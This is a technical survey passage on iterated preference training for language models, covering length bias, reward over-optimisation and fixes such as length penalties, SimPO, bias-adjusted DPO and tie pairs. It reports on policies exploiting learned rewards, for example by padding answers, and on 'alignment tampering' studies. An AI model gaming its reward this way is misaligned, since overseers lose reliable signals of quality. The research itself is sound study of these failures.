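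When each cycle continued training the previous cycle's model, the optimistic and mystical traits started near the initial model's level and grew in most settings, sometimes to an extreme. When each cycle restarted from the initial model and only the data carried over, the traits grew in only one setting, which combined a constant learning rate with a large dataset, and they stopped growing after the second cycle.

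The idealised theory predicts growth in both cases. According to *RLVF* (2024), if all chosen answers come from a model π⁺ and all rejected ones from a model π⁻, the reward that best fits the pairs is log(π⁺/π⁻). For the continued runs, the update is then

$$\pi_{t+1} \;\propto\; \pi_t\left(\frac{\pi_t}{\pi_0}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With β at 0.1, one of the values that Roe and colleagues used, this would multiply the model's total tilt by 11 in every cycle, or by 10 if each cycle restarted from π₀. The observed growth was far slower in the continued runs and mostly absent in the restarted ones, so training must have stopped well short of the optimum. The most likely explanation for the difference is that a restarted model has to cover the whole distance from the initial model in one short run, whereas a continued model adds to the distance it covered in earlier cycles.

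In one run that Roe and colleagues examined closely, the average number of characters per sentence fell sharply by the fourth cycle despite the amplification, and the mystical model wrote strings of short, repetitive reassurances. The scoring model still rated most of the strongly optimistic models as coherent.

The labels in this experiment always favoured the newest model, however extreme it had become. Roe and colleagues chose this rule to imitate users who keep preferring the latest version, and they acknowledge that real users might stop once a trait became extreme.

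## When do repeated rounds amplify a bias, and when do they correct it?

The main argument for iterated training is that it should correct the reward, because the answers that the reward overrates enter the next round's preference pairs, where a labeller can reject them. *D2PO* (2024) extends this idea to the labelling model, which keeps training on the policy's latest answers so that its labels stay accurate as the policy changes.

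New comparisons can correct a reward model that extrapolated wrongly, but not a bias in the labellers' own preferences. If labellers favour padded answers, they will favour them in the new pairs too, and a better reward model will only predict this preference more accurately.

Whether repeated rounds amplify or correct a length bias depends on how one round leads into the next, even if labellers see no merit in very long answers. Suppose labellers prefer longer answers up to 250 tokens and don't care about length beyond that. The original model's answers average 200 tokens, with a standard deviation of 50, so labellers prefer the longer answer in most first-round pairs. The reward model learns a slope of 0.005 per token and applies it at every length. With β at 0.1, the first round's policy then averages 325 tokens. Nearly all its answers are longer than 250 tokens, so labellers show almost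 no preference for length in the new pairs.

| Mean length (tokens) | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue from the latest model, newest pairs only | 325 | 325 | 325 |
| Restart from the original model, newest pairs only | 325 | 200 | 325 |
| Restart from the original model, all pairs so far | 325 | 255 | 255 |

These figures are invented, and are calculated on the assumption that every round reaches its optimum, that the starting model is also the reference model, and that a reward model trained on all the pairs learns where the preference for length ends. If the policy continues from the latest model, the corrected reward stops the answers from growing but does not shorten them again. If the policy restarts and the reward model is trained on only the newest pairs, the answers return to their original length, and the reward model makes the same mistake when trained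 on the next set of pairs. Only the last design settles at 255 tokens, which is the best policy for what the labellers actually want.

### Retraining the reward model every round

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, compared designs like these in a simulation. They used PPO rather than DPO, with a 410-million-parameter policy and reward models of 70 or 160 million parameters. A 7-billion-parameter reward model replaced the human labellers, so its score could serve as the true reward.

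In each of four rounds, the latest policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and the large model labelled them. Wolf and colleagues then trained a new small reward model and optimised the policy against it for 6,000 steps. They ran most designs with eight random seeds.

In the first round, the true reward fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point passed about 200. By the fourth round, policies that were restarted each round kept a positive true reward even at high divergence. The gap between the learned and true rewards had narrowed, so the new labels were correcting the learned reward.

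Most of the gains came in the first three rounds, and a little over-optimisation remained after the fourth. In every round, the distributions of the learned and true rewards moved apart again at high divergence. The reward model was accurate near the answers in its latest data, but a policy that moved far enough from those answers could still exploit it.

If performance levels off, that doesn't by itself show that the reward has become accurate. Lin and colleagues labelled two rounds with a separate reward model, which they never retrained, and the length-controlled win rate rose by 3.5 percentage points in the first round but only 0.3 in the second.

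Wolf and colleagues tried three ways of handling old preference pairs: discarding them, pooling all the pairs so far, and drawing equally from each round while keeping the total constant. Pooling worked best, but by the fourth round it gave the reward model four times as many pairs as the other two methods. Drawing equally from each round did only slightly better than using the newest pairs alone, so most of pooling's advantage probably came from having more data rather than from keeping earlier answers. Using only the newest pairs also improved on the first round, with no obvious sign of the cycle from the invented example.

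They also tried combining the reward models from different rounds. With the 70-million-parameter models, this did no better than using the latest one. With the larger models, two of the combinations, averaging the rewards and taking the lowest reward that any of the models gave, did almost as well as pooling the data.

### When the policy can't recover

The policy's starting point in each round had a large effect. When each round continued from the latest policy, the policy over-optimised again in the second round, and its average true reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. A comparable design that restarted the policy each round kept improving.

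Wolf and colleagues attribute this failure to a loss of variety in the policy's answers. Reinforcement learning works by making some of the policy's answers more likely than others, so it has little effect when the answers are nearly all alike. Starting each round from a mixture of old and new parameters gave steady improvement on average, but the runs that had over-optimised most did not recover. Restarting was the most robust choice, but it discarded the policy's progress.

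The penalty measured distance from each round's starting model, so continuing from the latest policy also replaced the reference model. The experiment can't show which of these two changes caused the damage. The penalty was also extremely weak, at 0.0001, which made over-optimisation easier.

More importantly, the experiment defined true quality as the large model's score. If that model favours long answers, policies that produce them will look better. The results show that new labels can bring the reward closer to the labeller's preferences, but not whether those preferences are biased.

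Wolf and colleagues also explain why the loop need not settle down. A reward model is performatively stable if optimising a policy against it, then retraining it on that policy's answers, gives the same reward model again. A known theorem guarantees steady progress towards such a point under certain conditions, one of which is that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the answers. PPO generally breaks this condition, since a slightly different reward can lead to a very different policy. The invented example also breaks it, since changing the slope by 0.005 per token changes the average answer length by 125 tokens, and the second design never settles.

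### Safer answers, but no better code

Iterated DPO has given mixed results on real tasks. Xu, Fu and colleagues, whose three-answer counterexample showed how DPO can favour an answer missing from the preference comparisons, ran four rounds on a safety dataset. They started with Llama 2 7B, which they fine-tuned on safe answers. In each round, a learned reward model labelled new answers from the policy, and the latest policy became the reference model.

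| | Safe answers | Harmfulness score | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 71.8% | −3.50 | −1.62 |
| Iterated DPO, round 1 | 86.7% | −5.23 | −3.22 |
| Iterated DPO, round 2 | 99.7% | −8.83 | −3.27 |
| Iterated DPO, round 3 | 99.9% | −10.21 | −3.26 |
| Iterated DPO, round 4 | 99.9% | −11.07 | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.6% | −12.33 | 4.47 |

All the rows use the same fine-tuned starting model, and lower harmfulness scores are better. Models not used in training assigned the scores.

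Iteration corrected the original problem, since almost every answer became safe. But the answers were less helpful than after offline DPO, and three more rounds barely changed this. In the original data, the labels prioritised safety and rewarded helpfulness only when both answers were safe. From the second round on, nearly all answers were safe, so the same rule would mostly have rewarded helpfulness, but the harmfulness score kept falling instead.

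A reward model trained on earlier answers might have kept choosing the more cautious of two safe answers. Xu and colleagues did not test this, and it is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because PPO also used a learned reward and the model it trained became much more helpful.

On programming problems, they could replace the learned labeller with a nearly perfect one by running the model's programs on test cases. The model wrote five programs for each problem. The next table gives the share of introductory problems in the APPS benchmark that models solved with five attempts.

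| Code Llama model | Before preference training | Iterated DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 30.0% | 20.9% | 29.4% |
| 13B | 33.7% | 33.0% | 36.4% |
| 34B | 38.6% | 34.2% | 44.4% |

Iterated DPO made every model worse. On a harder set of competition problems, it lowered the largest model's success rate from 15.2 to 3.2 per cent, while PPO raised it to 22.4 per cent. Offline DPO reduced the rate to zero, and the model wrote many meaningless snippets of code.

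A biased labeller can't explain these failures, because the labels were accurate. DPO may be responsible, since it can lower the probability of both answers in a pair. The way Xu and colleagues built the pairs could also have contributed. When none of the five programs worked, they used a solution from the dataset as the chosen answer. For the hardest problems, the chosen answer was therefore a correct program that the policy might never have written, while the rejected answer was a faulty program that it had written.

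*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) tests the value of new answers more directly. Its full method improves the answers in the data between rounds and updates the reference model. A version that updated the reference model but kept the original answers had a lower win rate on out-of-distribution prompts. This result supports renewing the data, but the new answers were also meant to be better, so the test doesn't isolate the benefit of matching the current policy.

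### How the policy shapes its own comparisons

A model can learn a bias from accurate labels on its new answers even when the labeller doesn't share that bias. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model so that its better answers tended to contain the word "AI" and its worse ones did not. GPT-4.1 then ranked the model's answers by helpfulness and harmlessness. Between answers with similar content, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without "AI" 79 per cent of the time.

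In 41 per cent of the resulting preference pairs, only the chosen answer contained the word "AI". In 0.1 per cent, only the rejected answer did. After DPO, the share of answers containing the word rose from 19 to 100 per cent. The labels showed which answer was better but not why, so training reinforced the word along with the qualities that made the answer better.

Hahm and colleagues built this correlation into the model, so their experiment doesn't show how often such a correlation arises naturally. Length could plausibly behave the same way if a model's more careful answers also tend to be longer. Hahm and colleagues report that iterated training did not solve the problem without making the answers worse.

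Once every answer contains the word, no preference pair compares an answer that has it with one that doesn't, so even a labeller who dislikes the word can't express that preference. Similarly, if the policy stops writing short answers, a labeller who prefers them can't choose one. Restarting from the original model restores the variety, which may be part of why it works.

New comparisons can also keep a policy changing without it ever converging. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) analyses this mathematically for IPO, a method related to DPO. In this analysis, an answer's score is its average chance of beating an answer drawn from the data. When the policy supplies the data, a change in the policy changes every score.

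In the earlier case of three labellers, the pooled votes form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. If the policy writes A 80 per cent of the time and the others 10 per cent each, A's average chance of winning is 50 per cent, B's is 38 per cent and C's is 62 per cent. C does best because most of its opponents are A. Training then moves the policy towards C, after which B does best, and so on.

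Chen, He and colleagues prove that such cycles can persist when updates are large and most of the data comes from the current policy. When labellers agree strongly on a ranking, the same settings can instead make the policy collapse onto extreme choices. The researchers also identify settings under which the process converges, and show that DPO behaves similarly. Their model varies the share of on-policy answers separately from how far the reference model moves each round, whereas most experiments change them together.

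### Continuing, restarting and imitation

Roe and colleagues' personality-trait experiment provides the most direct comparison of starting points for DPO. Traits grew when cycles continued from the latest model but mostly did not when they restarted. When Roe and colleagues replaced DPO with supervised fine-tuning, in which each model imitates its predecessor's output, traits usually persisted or faded. They counted a trait as amplified if its score, out of 100, rose at least 15 points above its initial level in the fourth cycle or later. Of the 270 runs that trained on freely written documents, 12 met this definition.

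The few cases of growth were fragile. In one chat experiment, a trait grew when the first model had learned it from 24 examples but disappeared with 26. Roe and colleagues repeated several cases that had shown growth, using new random seeds. The growth returned in 43 of 170 runs when they kept the first model, and in 1 of 170 when they retrained it too.

Continuing from the latest model was not enough by itself to cause amplification. A single model trained on its own documents over many cycles without restarting showed no significant growth in its traits. DPO probably differs because it moves the model towards the newer model's answers and away from an older model's, whereas imitation gives it a fixed target to copy. Traits also grew when the rejected answers came from the model two cycles earlier rather than from the initial model.

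The newer model's answer wins every comparison in this design, so the pressure towards a trait is built in. The results show what can happen if labellers keep rewarding a trait, but not how often they do. Even under this constant pressure, a mystical tone grew strongly, cynicism about people grew moderately, and a tendency to give risky financial advice grew very little.

The starting point and the reference model again changed together, because each cycle penalised distance from its own starting model. Most DPO cycles used 40 to 160 preference pairs, far fewer than in ordinary preference training. A trait still grew in one of the restarted settings, so Roe and colleagues' conclusion that restarting eliminates amplification is slightly too strong.

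Restarting also does not stop a bias from passing between rounds through the training data. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, trained two 7-billion-parameter models over ten generations, restarting from the same base model each time. Every generation learned to imitate 50,000 passages written by the one before. The researchers measured how systematically the form of a sentence reflected its meaning. The score rose to 0.47 by the third generation, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth.

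Selecting the best 70 per cent of passages with a separate model, which tested them on tasks such as question answering, kept the score up, while selecting 70 per cent at random did not. The experiment used supervised training and measured the structure of language rather than a preferred trait. Still, the models changed a good deal even though no parameters carried over between rounds, and an outside check on the data prevented a decline that had occurred despite restarting the model each round.

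### A guarantee that doesn't cover quality

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* seems to offer a more optimistic answer for loops with no outside labeller. For a policy rewarded with the log of its own probability, it proves a bound on how uncertain the policy remains after T rounds. The bound is the sum of two terms, S and I_T, divided by γδ√n:

$$\Pr_x\big[\pi_T(y_T^*\mid x)\le 1-\delta\big]\;\lesssim\;\frac{S+I_T}{\gamma\delta\sqrt n}$$

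$$S=c^{-1/2},\qquad I_T=\kappa_0^{1/2}\,\big(1+\sqrt{nc}\big)^{-(T-1)/2}$$

y*_T is the policy's most likely answer to a prompt, and n is the number of pairs in each round. The left-hand side is the share of prompts on which the policy gives that answer a probability of at most 1 − δ. The symbol ≲ means that the inequality holds up to constants and logarithmic factors.

I_T depends on the initial model through κ₀, the average over prompts of one divided by the probability of the model's most likely answer. If that probability is one half for every prompt, κ₀ is 2. If it is one in 10,000, κ₀ is 10,000, and the most likely answer would appear only about once in 10,000 samples. A matching lower bound shows that a single round can fail when κ₀ is about as large as n.

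The proof makes several assumptions:

- The set of policies that training can reach contains the best policy for the objective.
- The policy's most likely answer always has a probability of at least c, for every prompt and in every round.
- That answer always leads the runner-up by a margin of at least γ in log-probability.
- β is no larger than about 1/√n.

I_T shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, and the paper concludes that iteration overcomes a poor starting model. But the benefit of iteration is much smaller than the exponential term suggests. Because c is a minimum over all rounds, including the initial model, κ₀ can never exceed 1/c, and so I_T is never larger than S. Further rounds can therefore at most halve the bound, ignoring the hidden factors.

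The bound also concerns the model's confidence in its answers rather than their quality. Suppose the initial model gives three answers probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent. With β at 1, each exact round squares these probabilities and rescales them. The first answer rises to 66 per cent, then 87 and then 98, whether or not it is the best. The theorem's condition on β would make this effect stronger. With 10,000 pairs, β would be about 0.01, and one exact round would raise the probabilities to the power of 101 before rescaling them.

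The theory therefore doesn't rule out a bias shared by judge and policy. The two are the same probability distribution, so they share every bias, and the result includes no outside measure of quality. If the most likely answer is bad, the theorem guarantees growing confidence in a bad answer. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* describes its result as a safeguard against a flawed model amplifying its own biases, but the proof supports this only in the sense that low initial confidence matters less in later rounds.

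This theory gives every answer the same number of tokens, so a bias towards length can't arise in it. The theory also doesn't describe the self-rewarding experiments in which answers grew longer, because those models graded answers with a written prompt rather than by the answers' probability.

### Which conditions have direct evidence

Repeated rounds are most likely to correct an error when the labeller can recognise it in the new answers and the policy can still return to better ones. They are most likely to amplify a bias when the labels favour it in every round and each policy builds on the previous one. The evidence is stronger for some of these design choices than for others.

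| Design choice | Tested directly? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New or old answers in the pairs | Yes, in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* | New answers did better, but were also meant to be of higher quality |
| Retrained or fixed labelling model | No | Experiments used one or the other throughout |
| Restarting or continuing | Partly, by Wolf and colleagues and Roe and colleagues | Restarting was safer, but the reference model changed too |
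| Keeping or replacing the reference model | For performance, not for bias | Replacing it gave a better model in maths experiments |
| Pooling or discarding old pairs | Yes, by Wolf and colleagues | Pooling did best, probably in large part because it added data |

The lack of a test of the labelling model matters most for length. The clearest runaway growth was in Liu and colleagues' experiment, which used a fixed reward model. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) also found that iterated DPO with labels from a reward model produced stronger formatting biases than offline DPO. Wolf and colleagues' reward models became more accurate when retrained, but they used much smaller policies, trained them with PPO and did not report answer lengths. Retraining the labelling model probably reduces extrapolation errors, but it would not remove a preference for length that the labellers themselves hold.

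## Which changes to the loss or the pairs keep length in check?

The simplest remedy for over-long answers is to subtract a fixed amount from the reward for every token. Park and colleagues added such a penalty to DPO, and a penalty of the same form later stopped runaway growth in answer length during iterated training. Other researchers have averaged the reward over tokens, estimated labellers' preference for length from their votes, or added pairs in which length makes no difference to quality. All of these methods require someone to identify length, or whichever feature is at fault, before training starts.

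### A penalty for every token

Park and colleagues start from the usual objective and take α off the reward for each of the |y| tokens in an answer:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y) - \alpha|y|\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here r is still the reward behind the labels, including any taste for length that the labellers have. The derivation of DPO works as before with r − α|y| in place of r, and the reward expressed through its best policy becomes

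$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x) + \alpha|y|$$

In the gap between two rewards, β log Z(x) cancels but α|y| doesn't, which gives the loss

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l) + \alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)\Big]$$

The extra term attributes part of each label to length, so the implicit reward only has to explain the rest. Before training, all implicit rewards are zero and the extra term alone decides how much a pair counts. With α at 0.01, the weights are:

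| Chosen answer | Predicted chance that it wins | Weight in the update |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens longer | 73% | 0.27 |
| Same length | 50% | 0.50 |
| 100 tokens shorter | 27% | 0.73 |

The model therefore learns most from pairs in which the shorter answer won.

The right α depends on how much the labellers reward length. If their reward rises by c per token, the implicit reward should rise by c − α. In the earlier invented example, c was 0.005, β was 0.1 and the policy's answers grew by 125 tokens. An α of 0.005 would remove all of that growth, 0.004 would leave 25 tokens of it, and 0.01 would make answers 125 tokens shorter than the reference model's. Developers don't know c in advance, so they have to tune α and can set it too high or too low.

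Park and colleagues' main comparison is between ordinary DPO at β = 0.5 and length-penalised models with a smaller β, which produced answers of about the same length. The penalised models had win rates close to 20 per cent higher in dialogue and 15 per cent higher in summaries, and had moved further from the reference model. This suggests that the penalty limits length while still letting the policy change in other ways, whereas a large β restricts those changes too.

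At equal β, the penalty made answers much shorter. The win rate rose slightly in dialogue and fell slightly in summaries, but neither change was statistically significant. GPT-4 was the judge and tends to favour long answers, so the shorter answers may be somewhat better than the win rate indicates.

The paper reports some settings inconsistently, so anyone repeating these experiments should check them. It gives β as 0.01 for some of the matched models, but the values it lists for training are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05, so 0.1 is probably the intended value. For summaries, one passage gives α as 0.2 and 0.5, but the plots in the appendix show 0.02 and 0.05.

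Good values of α also don't carry over from one experiment to another. In Park and colleagues' small test with Phi-2, an α of 0.05 removed only 7 of the 24 tokens that DPO had added to the average answer. When Ferrara and colleagues tried 0.02 on a different dataset with a 0.5-billion-parameter model, answers shrank to 138 tokens, less than half the length of the reference model's answers.

### Averaging over tokens

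Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, replaced the implicit reward with the average log-probability of an answer's tokens, and dropped the reference model:

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(A_w - A_l) - \gamma\big)\Big]$$

Here A_w and A_l are the averages for the chosen and rejected answers. The margin γ makes the loss push the chosen answer's reward further above the rejected one's. Since there is no reference model to depart from, β now only scales the rewards.

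The argument for averaging is that summing log-probabilities penalises long answers. If every token has a log-probability of −0.5, an answer of 100 tokens scores −50 and one of 300 tokens scores −150. For the longer answer to score higher, its tokens would have to average above about −0.17, so training would inflate the probability of long sequences. With averaging, both answers start with a score of −0.5.

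This is a strong argument against using a plain sum as the reward, but a weaker one against DPO, whose log-ratio already offsets some of the dependence on length, as Meng and colleagues acknowledge. In their measurements, the rank correlation between an answer's average log-probability and its length was 0.82 for SimPO without averaging, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO itself.

The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after one round of training. Meng and colleagues fine-tuned the two base models themselves before preference training.

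| Starting model | DPO | DPO with Park and colleagues' penalty | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 15.1% | 17.4% | 21.5% |
| Mistral 7B, instruct | 26.8% | 27.3% | 32.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 18.2% | 17.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 40.3% | 41.1% | 44.7% |

The length penalty helped only a little, and in one case not at all. But Meng and colleagues tried values of α from 0.05 to 1, and Park and colleagues used none above 0.05 for summaries, so a weaker penalty might have done better.

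Averaging accounts for much of SimPO's advantage. Without it, the win rate of the first model in the table fell from 21.5 to 11.9 per cent, below DPO's, and the model wrote long, repetitive text. Keeping the averaging but setting the margin to zero lowered the win rate to 16.8 per cent.

SimPO doesn't always produce shorter answers than DPO, though. Its answers were slightly shorter for the Llama 3 instruct model but up to 26 per cent longer in the other three settings. Meng and colleagues argue that it still exploits length very little, because its length-controlled win rate is consistently higher than its raw one. But in their results for the Mistral instruct model, the controlled rate was lower, at 32.1 per cent compared with 34.8.

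Dropping the reference model cut SimPO's training time by about 20 per cent and its memory use by about 10 per cent, but removed the only term in the loss that limits how far the policy moves. Meng and colleagues rely on a low learning rate and varied data instead, and acknowledge that the policy could in principle exploit its reward. SimPO also adds a setting to tune, γ. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the Llama 3 base model scored 46 per cent before preference training, 39 per cent after DPO and 32 per cent after SimPO. However, SimPO did slightly better than DPO on two of the other three models.

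An average can also reward padding. If an answer's 100 tokens average −0.5, adding 100 predictable tokens at −0.1 raises the average to −0.3. Meng and colleagues never used their reward to label new answers, but in a loop that used it this way, predictable filler could help an answer be chosen as the preferred one.

### Discounting the excess tokens

*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* proposes a compromise known as LD-DPO. It counts tokens in full up to the length of the shorter answer in the pair, m, and discounts the rest of the longer answer:

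$$\log\hat\pi(y\mid x) = \sum_{t\le m}\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}) + \lambda\sum_{t>m}\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

With λ at 1 this is ordinary DPO, and with λ at 0 the loss ignores everything past token m. In the earlier example of a 300-token winner and a 100-token loser, with a log-ratio of 0.01 per token and β at 0.1, DPO gives the winner a lead of 0.2. That lead falls to 0.1 when λ is 0.5 and to zero when λ is 0. The paper recommends a smaller λ for models that are more sensitive to length, and aims to keep some preference for longer answers where it is genuine.

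LD-DPO discounts a token according to its position, regardless of what the token adds. If a long answer won because it reached the right conclusion in its last paragraph, LD-DPO gives less weight to the part that made it win. SamPO samples tokens from the whole of the longer answer, so it spreads this loss of signal evenly.

### Learning the labellers' bias from their votes

Ferrara and colleagues' method, BA-DPO (bias-adjusted DPO), puts a term in the same place as the length penalty but learns its size. In the simplest version, a single number b represents all annotators' shared bias:

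$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l) + b\,(\delta_w - \delta_l)\big)\Big]$$

For length, δ is 1 for an answer with at least 1.5 times as many words as the other and 0 otherwise. In pairs with such a difference, the longer answer won 73 per cent of the votes, which corresponds to log-odds of 0.99. For the 0.5-billion-parameter model, b settled at about 0.8, so the method attributed most of this advantage to bias and the rest to the implicit reward. With b at 0.8 and equal implicit rewards, a pair gets a weight of 0.31 if the longer answer won and 0.69 if the shorter one did.

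The votes alone cannot determine b. Adding 0.1 to the reward of every long answer and subtracting 0.1 from b leaves every predicted vote unchanged, but with β at 0.1, it multiplies the policy's odds of writing a long answer rather than a short one by 2.7. Ferrara and colleagues resolve this by starting the policy at the reference model and giving b a much higher learning rate, so that b fits the shared preference before the policy does.

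The result therefore depends on which of the two learns faster. In their experiment with signed names, the share of the gender bias that was removed fell from 93 to 72 per cent when they quadrupled the policy's learning rate, although b barely changed. They ran each setting once.

A single bias shared by all annotators removed about half of DPO's lengthening. A separate bias for each of the 227 annotators removed only 17 per cent, because each bias received few updates. Randomly reassigning the votes to annotators gave almost the same result as using the separate biases with the true assignments, so knowing who cast each vote was unnecessary.

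Ferrara and colleagues also tested a weaker length penalty (α = 0.005) and SamPO. They measured how often the implicit reward predicted annotators' votes on new pairs. The gap in the table is the reward's accuracy on pairs with a clear length difference minus its accuracy on the other pairs, in percentage points.

| | 0.5B model: tokens | 0.5B model: gap | 8B model: tokens | 8B model: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
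| Reference model | 289 | – | 310 | – |
| DPO | 385 | 12.6 | 378 | 9.5 |
| BA-DPO, shared b | 341 | 1.9 | 344 | 3.4 |
| Length penalty | 311 | −4.0 | 317 | −3.8 |
| SamPO | 421 | 8.8 | 383 | 6.1 |

They conclude that BA-DPO nearly removes the bias and that the length penalty reverses it, since a negative gap suggests that the reward now favours shorter answers. Yet the penalised models still wrote slightly longer answers than the reference model. The reward's behaviour on the annotators' pairs evidently doesn't determine how long the policy's own answers will be, much as Park and colleagues found for ordinary DPO.

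A gap near zero is also a weak sign of success, because a reward that had learned nothing would have a gap of zero too. In a closely matched set of runs with the smaller model, DPO's implicit reward predicted 64 per cent of votes when the answers clearly differed in length and 52 per cent otherwise. With BA-DPO, the figures were 53 and 52 per cent. DPO's reward had apparently learned to predict votes mostly from length.

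Correcting for one feature can shift the bias to another. With α at 0.02, the collapsed answers used Markdown 70 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent under DPO. BA-DPO has a related weakness. In the signature experiment, where the simulated annotators were biased about both gender and race, Ferrara and colleagues corrected only for gender and removed 28 per cent of the gender bias, instead of about 90, and almost none of the racial bias.

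### Adding pairs of equal quality

*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) adds training pairs without changing the loss. In these pairs, called ties, the two answers are equally good but differ in the spurious feature, and the chosen answer is picked at random. A model that relies on the feature will be confidently wrong on half the ties, and training on them reduces that reliance.

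Their theory uses a simplified policy whose log-probabilities are a weighted sum of features, and assumes that rewards are small. Suppose there are only two features, quality and length. Let μ_q and μ_ℓ be the average amounts by which chosen answers exceed rejected ones in each, in units that make the mean squared difference 1. Let ρ be the average product of the two differences, which is positive if better answers tend to be longer. The weight on length in the implicit reward is then

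$$w_\ell = \frac{2(\mu_\ell - \rho\,\mu_q)}{1-\rho^2}$$

The formula contains both sources they identify. Mean bias is the μ_ℓ term, which matters when chosen answers are longer on average. Correlation leakage is the ρμ_q term, which matters when length and quality are correlated, because some of the weight that belongs on quality ends up on length. By their theorem, either one generally gives length a nonzero weight.

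But the two cancel when labellers follow the Bradley–Terry model and judge quality alone. Suppose μ_q is 0.2 and ρ is 0.5. Chosen answers will still be longer on average, with μ_ℓ at 0.1, because better answers tend to be longer, but the formula gives a weight of exactly zero. The full DPO loss gives the same result with unlimited data if the model can represent quality correctly.

A length gap in the data therefore doesn't by itself make DPO favour length. That happens only if length predicts the label even between answers of equal quality, for instance because labellers like long answers, or if the model measures quality poorly and uses length as a substitute. If labellers' preference for length raises μ_ℓ to 0.15 in the example, the weight on length becomes 0.13 and the weight on quality drops from 0.40 to 0.33.

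More pairs of the same kind would not help, because they leave these averages unchanged. The reliance on length does harm only when the link between length and quality is different after training. A policy can cause this change by starting to pad its answers.

Ties add length differences that predict nothing. If a share a of the training pairs are ordinary and the ties have a mean squared length difference of s², the weight becomes

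$$w_\ell = \frac{2a(\mu_\ell - \rho\,\mu_q)}{a(1-\rho^2) + (1-a)s^2}$$

In the example, if a quarter of the pairs were ties with s² = 5, the weight on length would fall from 0.13 to 0.04 and the weight on quality would rise from 0.33 to 0.38. Ties work best when the tied answers differ greatly in length. In this simple case, they also shrink the weight on length towards zero without changing its sign, and leave it at zero if it started there, whereas a length penalty would teach an unbiased model to prefer short answers.

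Moya, Semendinger and colleagues tested language models on invented hotel comparisons. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, while features such as lobby size and number of employees were only correlated with quality in the training data.

| Accuracy | Ordinary DPO | DPO with ties |
|---|---|---|
| Same correlations as in training | 92.3% | 92.4% |
| Correlations removed | 74.0% | 82.9% |
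| Correlations reversed | 64.2% | 86.7% |

The ties improved accuracy on the altered tests without lowering it on the original one. Oddly, the model did better with reversed correlations than with none, perhaps because it had overcorrected or because the tests differed in difficulty. The experiment measured choices between hotels, so it doesn't show whether ties would make a model's written answers shorter.

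Finding ties for real answers is harder, because somebody has to judge that two answers of different lengths are equally good. Near-ties are enough in theory, but the judge's bias remains. A commenter on *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a post about the paper, imagines two measures of quality, one quick and one careful. The person replying agrees that ties chosen with the careful measure can reduce reliance on the quick one's errors, but can't correct errors in the careful measure.

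Existing datasets may already contain candidates, such as the 26 per cent of judgements that Ferrara and colleagues discarded because annotators had marked them as ties. However, annotators who like long answers might rate a padded answer equal to a better short one, and such ties would preserve part of the bias.

### Choosing which ties to use

Some ties are much more useful for training than others. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) start with a model already trained with DPO and look at the margin m, the gap between the model's implicit rewards for the two answers in a tie. If m is zero, the model is already indifferent and learns nothing from the tie.

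They create candidate ties by altering the spurious feature of a chosen answer while keeping its quality roughly the same. For length, this could mean padding the answer with redundant text. They then rank the candidates in one of two ways:

- By influence, which estimates how far each tie would reduce the model's reliance on the feature. This takes the slope of the loss on every tie and an estimate of the loss's curvature. It also requires a measure of the reliance itself, which for neural networks comes from a separate set of ties.
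- By the size of the margin, which takes only the probabilities that the model and its reference give to each answer.

Ranking ties by influence picks the best set when their total weight in training is small. It can also identify ties that would make the problem worse. The margin can be used as a substitute that takes less compute. If the feature differences follow a particular normal distribution, a tie's expected influence is proportional to m·tanh(m/2), so a tie with a margin of 2 has about 76 times the expected influence of one with a margin of 0.2.

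Moya, Matlia and colleagues report that both methods needed fewer ties than random selection to reduce reliance by a similar amount, including in large language models. But both still need a reliable way to change length without changing quality. If padding makes answers worse, the model learns from the supposed ties to ignore a real difference in quality.

### Reweighting and filtering the pairs already collected

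Developers can also change how much each existing pair counts. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) did this for a 9-billion-parameter reward model. They estimated how giving each training pair more weight would affect the model's loss on different parts of RM-Bench, a benchmark that includes the same answers in short, detailed and heavily formatted versions. From these estimates they calculated weights that should lower the loss where style points to the wrong answer and raise it where style points to the right one, and then retrained the model.

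| RM-Bench comparisons | Original weights | New weights |
|---|---|---|
| Better answer is longer or more formatted | 87.6% | 73.6% |
| Both answers in the same style | 70.6% | 69.1% |
| Better answer is shorter or plainer | 42.4% | 56.6% |

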